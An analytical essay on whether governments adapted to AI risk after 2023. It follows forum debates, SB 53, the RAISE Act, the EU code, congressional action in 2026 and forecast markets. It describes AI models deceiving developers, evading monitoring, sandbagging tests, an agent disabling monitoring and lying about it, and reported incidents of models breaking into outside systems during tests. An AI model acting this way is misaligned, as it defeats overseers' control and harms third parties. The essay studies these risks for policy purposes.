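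Harrison Durland asked for a systematic set of case studies showing how often political talk of this kind leads to real action. He feared that governments would delay or dilute their plans and then move on to the next crisis. His request was reasonable, because Barnett and his critics were both arguing from examples they had chosen.

Even a regulator free of industry influence could fail if AI improved too quickly. One commenter imagined AI systems that could do all the work of AI research, so that each generation built the next. Governments might have plenty of rules by then, but could not revise them fast enough. Barnett expected progress to take years, and had written that Yudkowsky's basement scenario, "at least as it was literally portrayed", now looked very unlikely.

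One commenter called recent events a mild win for Yudkowsky. This commenter thought takeoff would most likely take months, and that weeks were more likely than years. Others found the claim baffling because Yudkowsky had described a small team with secret insights, whereas investors now valued individual AI laboratories at around $100 billion. The commenter then agreed that Yudkowsky was wrong insofar as he had predicted that hobbyists would build AGI, and said the "win" referred only to the speed of takeoff.

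Another participant denied that the basement had been a prediction about obscurity. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had separated the question of how intelligent a program could become from that of who would build it. On this reading, he and Hanson were debating whether AGI needed one or two major insights or many smaller ones. Someone else replied that Hanson had emphasised "content", meaning the knowledge and routines a mind accumulates, and that events had supported his view more than Yudkowsky's.

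The transcript partly supports each side. Yudkowsky did separate the two questions, but he also said that he did not expect the decisive change to come from a large existing industry. The distinction matters a great deal for regulation. If AI comes from famous companies and then improves within weeks, governments can write rules and still be overtaken. The events of 2023 showed that AI was not being developed in a hidden basement project, but they provide little evidence about whether such rapid improvement will happen.

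Greg Colbourn thought that even well-written rules would fail unless they stopped development. Barnett had seen no strong evidence that alignment was hard enough to require an indefinite pause, but Colbourn saw no strong evidence that it wasn't, because he considered catastrophe the default result of building AGI. He estimated that people were accepting a roughly 10% risk of catastrophe from AGI, at least 1,000 times the risk they accept from nuclear power. It worried him that a moratorium had not been under consideration at the Bletchley summit.

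A commenter on LessWrong took a similar view, arguing that engineers on dangerous projects can normally explain the basics of how their systems work and predict what they will do, but AI developers could not. The commenter therefore found the 2023 measures only slightly encouraging, insofar as they made an eventual worldwide halt more likely. The commenter also guessed that people's views on the difficulty of alignment mostly explained their views on whether governments were competent.

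Barnett had already granted much of this. He said that his disagreement with proposals for a pause was often about how hard alignment is, not how society would respond. JWS, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, linked the two, arguing that bad regulation matters little if disaster is coming soon anyway, but that if there is more time and alignment is fairly easy, a law that backfires could be a bigger danger than misaligned AI. More news about what governments were doing would probably not have brought Barnett and Colbourn much closer to agreement.

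### Whether to persuade the public

Barnett's critics also thought he had dismissed public advocacy too quickly. One pointed out that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important problem, so campaigners still had plenty to do. The same critic argued that getting rules early was worthwhile even if governments would have adopted them eventually, because officials would have more time to find and correct mistakes. Barnett should have found this persuasive, since he wanted governments to start with modest rules and improve them.

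He answered that he objected to campaigns that "merely raise awareness" and to proposals that lacked nuance. When another reader asked for an example, he mentioned some proposals to pause AI, especially those with no way to adjust the restrictions as new evidence arrived.

In a separate Effective Altruism Forum post that year, one writer worried that advocacy had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than a decade away, the warnings of extinction might look silly by 2028, and leaders who had staked their reputations on them might not listen when the danger was real. One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the most powerful systems took decades to arrive, so few people would see the warnings as false alarms.

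The complaint that Barnett named few neglected problems also matters for strategy. A critic asked what regulators would fail to notice if they could adapt to something as difficult as deception. The critic thought the community should move to the hardest problems if outsiders were going to solve the easier ones, and that deception might well be among the hardest. Barnett pointed to value drift and to writing well-targeted policy, which he called a hard problem that societies had often failed to solve. Another commenter suggested raising far more money for AI safety.

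JWS tried to explain why the community had misjudged governments. Many of its members in the San Francisco Bay Area were libertarians who assumed that governments would do nothing useful, though JWS conceded that this stereotype was too broad. Some had treated Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" as a reason to ignore politics. Others expected such a fast takeoff that policy would not matter, or saw AI risk as a purely technical problem. JWS also noted that two well-known models for forecasting AI progress left out political reactions that might slow it.

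Lukas Finnveden defended Yudkowsky's essay, which describes politics as important but a terrible subject for learning to think rationally. JWS replied that readers had taken the essay much further than Yudkowsky did. Barnett raised the more serious problem that his own broadly libertarian outlook had led him to expect regulation, because governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, even if badly. Distrust of government therefore does not explain why anyone predicted no rules.

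SammyDMartin had a simpler explanation for the surprise of 2023, which assumed little about anyone's politics. In 2021, governments were doing nothing because officials had not yet understood the evidence, and people who already understood how much AI would change the world wrongly concluded that governments were incapable. Once officials understood the evidence, they acted on it.

By 2026 some writers were using the criticism of the community's insularity to argue for a mass movement. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that the community relied too heavily on private meetings between experts and officials. This left the public debate to populists and to industry lobbyists such as Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that had reported raising over $75 million. Politicians respond to organised voters,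 but existential risk came last among AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 poll, so the article recommends alliances with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

MIRI had changed its approach too. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Soares had "pivoted hard toward public outreach" after decades of treating it as a distraction. They met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the following month. The change is striking because Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that even dramatic events would not lead the public to the right conclusions. It still fits his view of alignment, because stopping a rich industry from building its main product takes political power, even if expert advisers may be able to improve a testing rule.

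Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, disagrees. He told Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and he worries that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favour of causes that draw crowds. He thinks the community's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. This resembles Barnett's position in 2023, although Barnett mainly feared bad rules about AI risk and Leicht fears rules about other issues. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht notes that some advocates want a movement because they think persuading elites is no longer enough to overcome industry lobbying and an unsympathetic US administration.

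In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim accepts part of each argument. He considers it optimistic, "if not naive", to expect strong technocratic rules in the current political climate, but he thinks the foundations of a populist coalition look shaky.

The campaign group ControlAI has tried talking about extinction directly, using advertisements for the public and emails to politicians. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. If so, campaigners may not need to hide the subject behind more popular causes. But the group used both methods at once, so its figures can't be used to tell whether the public advertising helped. Supporting a campaign is also much easier for a lawmaker than passing a law.

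## How the predictions stand at the end of 2026

The critic who bet on Barnett's Manifold question also thought Barnett was declaring success too soon, and named three ways the path to sensible regulation could get harder. The executive order might direct fewer resources to catastrophic risk than people hoped, a Republican president might undo much of it, or Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, might lose office to someone less interested in AI. Barnett replied that he was predicting that rules would tighten over time. Within fifteen months, Sunak had lost office and a Republican president had revoked the order.

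### What the reversal undid

Sunak's defeat in July 2024 did less damage than the critic feared. The new Labour government kept the institute he had founded, renaming it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but campaigners were still asking for them in 2026.

The American reversal went further. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty, the part of the order that mattered most to the AI risk community, because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not finished it. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, still gave a 15% chance that reporting requirements would be in place at the end of the year (*If Trump is elected president in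 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025).

Some effects of Biden's AI order outlasted its revocation. Federal agencies had turned it into guidelines for their own sectors, and these guidelines reached private companies through safety requirements in government contracts, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*. The Commerce Department kept its AI safety researchers. State legislators later reused the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

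One advocate who talked to Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they disliked regulation in general and wanted to reject everything Biden had done, but were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk from AI. If that is typical, Biden's order was vulnerable mainly because a Democratic president had issued it alone. Still, AI became more capable in 2025 while federal rules became looser, the opposite of what Barnett's trajectory implies. He didn't say when each tightening should come, so one year of looser rules does not refute him, but it shows that rules need not follow capability in the short run.

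### What California, New York and Europe require

California's legislators, by contrast, passed two AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 made California the first state with a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

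Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A model's deception of its developer counts as such an incident if it meets three conditions:

- the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour;
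- the way it does so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Legislators defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by, for example, giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An agent that disabled its monitoring and then lied about it would clearly meet the first condition. If this happened in ordinary use, whether the company had to report it would depend on the third condition, and the company would be the first to judge whether that condition was met.

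The exception for evaluations is sensible, because a company that had to report every deception it provoked in testing might test less. But researchers produce model organisms and similar demonstrations deliberately, so the exception also keeps much of the evidence Barnett was counting on out of these reports. Some of that evidence could reach the state in other ways. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and publish a plan that covers the risk of a model circumventing oversight during that use.

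These rules require a company to describe how it handles the risk, follow its own description and report certain failures. They don't require it to use the methods Barnett listed, such as altering a model's weights or searching its internal workings for hidden motives. A company that put little effort into looking for deception would find few failures to report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now defines reportable deception in almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the rewritten version on 27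 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The rewriting removed the strongest part of the bill New York legislators passed in June 2025, a requirement that companies avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had praised the bill for this requirement, one of the contrasts with California drawn in its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The final act penalizes companies for missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents and broken safety plans, and lets each company write its own plan. Harrison Durland had feared in 2023 that governments would dilute their proposals. In both states, the governor insisted on something weaker than legislators had first passed, although each state still ended up with more rules than it had before.

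Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most capable models for loss of control. They also agree to use evaluation methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. This is closer to what Barnett described than either state law, but his forecast concerned the United States. Companies can also decline to sign the code and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

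Republicans in Washington have tried to stop states from making such rules. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. The order does not override any state law unless agencies or courts take further action. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* therefore advised companies to assume that California's and New York's requirements would both apply in the near term.

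### Congress in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Congress received the kind of warning that Hobbhahn had imagined people forgetting within a week. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless but found no attempt at concealment, so California's deception clause would probably not cover these cases.

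In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products posed existential risks. Members of both parties responded within a week (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger to computer systems, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. In 2023, Blumenthal had suggested that Sam Altman's fear for humanity's existence might really be about jobs. Yudkowsky had predicted that politicians would keep interpreting new evidence in terms of old worries, but Blumenthal, at least, had stopped doing so.

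Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted a comprehensive bill called the FRONTIER Act. Each pair included a Democrat and a Republican. Lieu also suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the most powerful senators involved, were negotiating a stronger bill. It would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, although a company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. These details come from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relied on a Reuters report based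 on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published any text.

Cruz had attacked the 2023 order as a plan to control speech, so his part in these talks is some evidence for Barnett's view that politicians come to take AI risk seriously. But Cruz described the problem as biological and nuclear threats, which lawmakers find easier to picture than a model with hidden aims. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. That disagreement matters a great deal for Barnett's forecast about deception, because a company that grades its own tests has less reason to look hard for deception.

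None of this moved quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections, and he warned against smothering American innovation. On 14 September Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet.

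Barnett had expected governments to sympathise with many of effective altruists' concerns, "including human disempowerment", but Trump, the president of the country with the leading AI companies, flatly rejected the concern about disempowerment. His reasons were largely economic, which fits better with Hobbhahn's expectation that economic incentives would overpower governments than with Schubert's doubts about it.

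Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill without a formal vote. Companies, not the government, would control the switch. He thought this was the only idea achievable in the near term. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them. No binding federal law on the safety of advanced models appears to have passed by early December. Solender points out that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws only after crises, such as the pandemic. If so, federal regulation may arrive in sudden steps after something goes badly wrong, which would make it hard to follow Barnett's preferred method of starting modestly and adjusting.

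### Public opinion and the forecasts

Barnett also expected public fear of AI to grow as AI became more capable. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. Concern jumped after ChatGPT appeared, then stayed level for almost two years while the models improved greatly. That looks more like a reaction to novelty than a steady response to growing capabilities, although the last of these surveys came a year before the incidents of 2026.

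Pew's question does not measure how much priority people give AI, since a person can worry about AI and still care much more about prices or immigration. Barnett's critic therefore preferred to forecast the share of Americans who call AI the country's most important problem. That share was below 1% in 2023 and would have to rise more than tenfold by January 2028 for the critic to be wrong.

Several people in the 2023 discussion attached numbers to their views. The critic's three forecasts applied only if transformative AI did not arrive first.

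| Forecast | Probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US will adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models (Barnett) | 60–90% | Open. Two states require companies to report some deception, but not to test for it in any particular way |
| Fewer than 10% of Americans will call AI the most important problem in January 2028 (the critic) | 75% | Open |
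| US rules will be less strict in January 2028 than when the previous president left office, if a Republican wins in 2024 (the critic) | 35%, withdrawn as badly worded | A Republican won. Federal rules are looser, state rules stricter |
| In January 2030 Evan Hubinger, a leading researcher on deceptive alignment, will think the risk from it would have been at least 50% higher without work by people worried about existential risk (the critic) | 60% | Open |
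| By late 2025, respected AI safety experts from different camps will clearly call the 2023 order largely unhelpful or disappointing (another commenter) | About 40% | Deadline passed. No agreed test for settling it |
| Hobbyists or a small team will build AGI (a third commenter) | About 15% | Open. Large companies still build the leading models |

The critic withdrew one forecast partly because much of Biden's order might not take effect for some time, which would make it hard to say how strict the rules had been when he left office. This is roughly what happened. The forecast could be called correct so far if only federal rules count, but wrong if California's and New York's are included.

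The 40% forecast is hard to judge for a similar reason. The forecaster had worried that the order might serve as cover for speeding up AI, move safety experts into government jobs with little influence, or fail to lead to better policy. Trump's revocation makes the last worry look reasonable, but an expert could think the order was well designed and still be disappointed that it lasted less than fifteen months.

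Barnett's own Manifold question stood at 82% in February 2026, inside the range he gave in 2023. California had signed SB 53 more than four months earlier. If traders had thought that its deception clause satisfied Barnett's question, the price should have been close to 100%, so they were presumably waiting for something more demanding. The price was listed on the page of another Manifold question, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which had a harder test. That question required the US to pass rules intended to make it illegal for leading companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities, and it resolved "no".

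Forecasters on Metaculus were less confident about a related question. In June 2026, 34 of them gave a 45% chance that, before 2035, the US would require an accredited body to carry out safety evaluations concerning global catastrophe. These criteria differ from Barnett's in ways that explain much of the gap. A law that made developers test their own models for deception could fulfil Barnett's forecast without meeting the Metaculus criteria. A law that required evaluations only for biological weapons might meet the Metaculus criteria without fulfilling Barnett's forecast.

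The same Metaculus listing showed a 35% chance that the US would mandate AI safety checks before 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A very similar question had stood at 25% in November 2025, so forecasters seem to have become more hopeful even before most of that summer's incidents became public.

Two shorter bets will settle at the end of December 2026. In May, traders on Manifold gave a 26% chance to *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Any new federal safety requirement on private developers would count, including a duty to report incidents. A month later they gave 35% to *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*. For that question, only a new law or a final, binding agency rule specifically for models about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in areas such as hacking would count. The narrower question oddly had the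 higher price, and such prices are at best a rough guide.

### Whether regulators adapted to evidence of deception

Barnett's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his post gives a fairer test of his view than any single law. He wrote that the important question was whether society had the tools to adjust its policies as evidence came in about what models could do and how hard alignment was, rather than whether current regulation could prevent future harm.

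The UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

California's legislators responded to expert advice about risks of this kind. In SB 53 they cited a report by experts the governor had convened and named loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI. Deception of a developer, which Habryka had expected governments to handle badly, is now a defined legal category in the two states. According to LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, Germany is also creating an AI Security Institute to evaluate frontier models and intends it to join the international network of such bodies.

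The means of revising these rules are weaker. ARI complained that SB 53 "lacks updateability" because its drafters acknowledged that it might become outdated but only required an agency to report on this each year. Legislators would still have to pass a new law to change it. They also wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A fixed threshold of computing power is especially likely to become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation.

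Much of the adjustment therefore falls to the companies. Large developers in California must review their safety plans at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that learned that its models were hiding their aims could improve its tests without waiting for a legislature, but it could also weaken its plan, as long as it published its reasons. New York's new office will have some power to write regulations and, starting in January 2028, must publish a yearly report with any changes to the law that it recommends.
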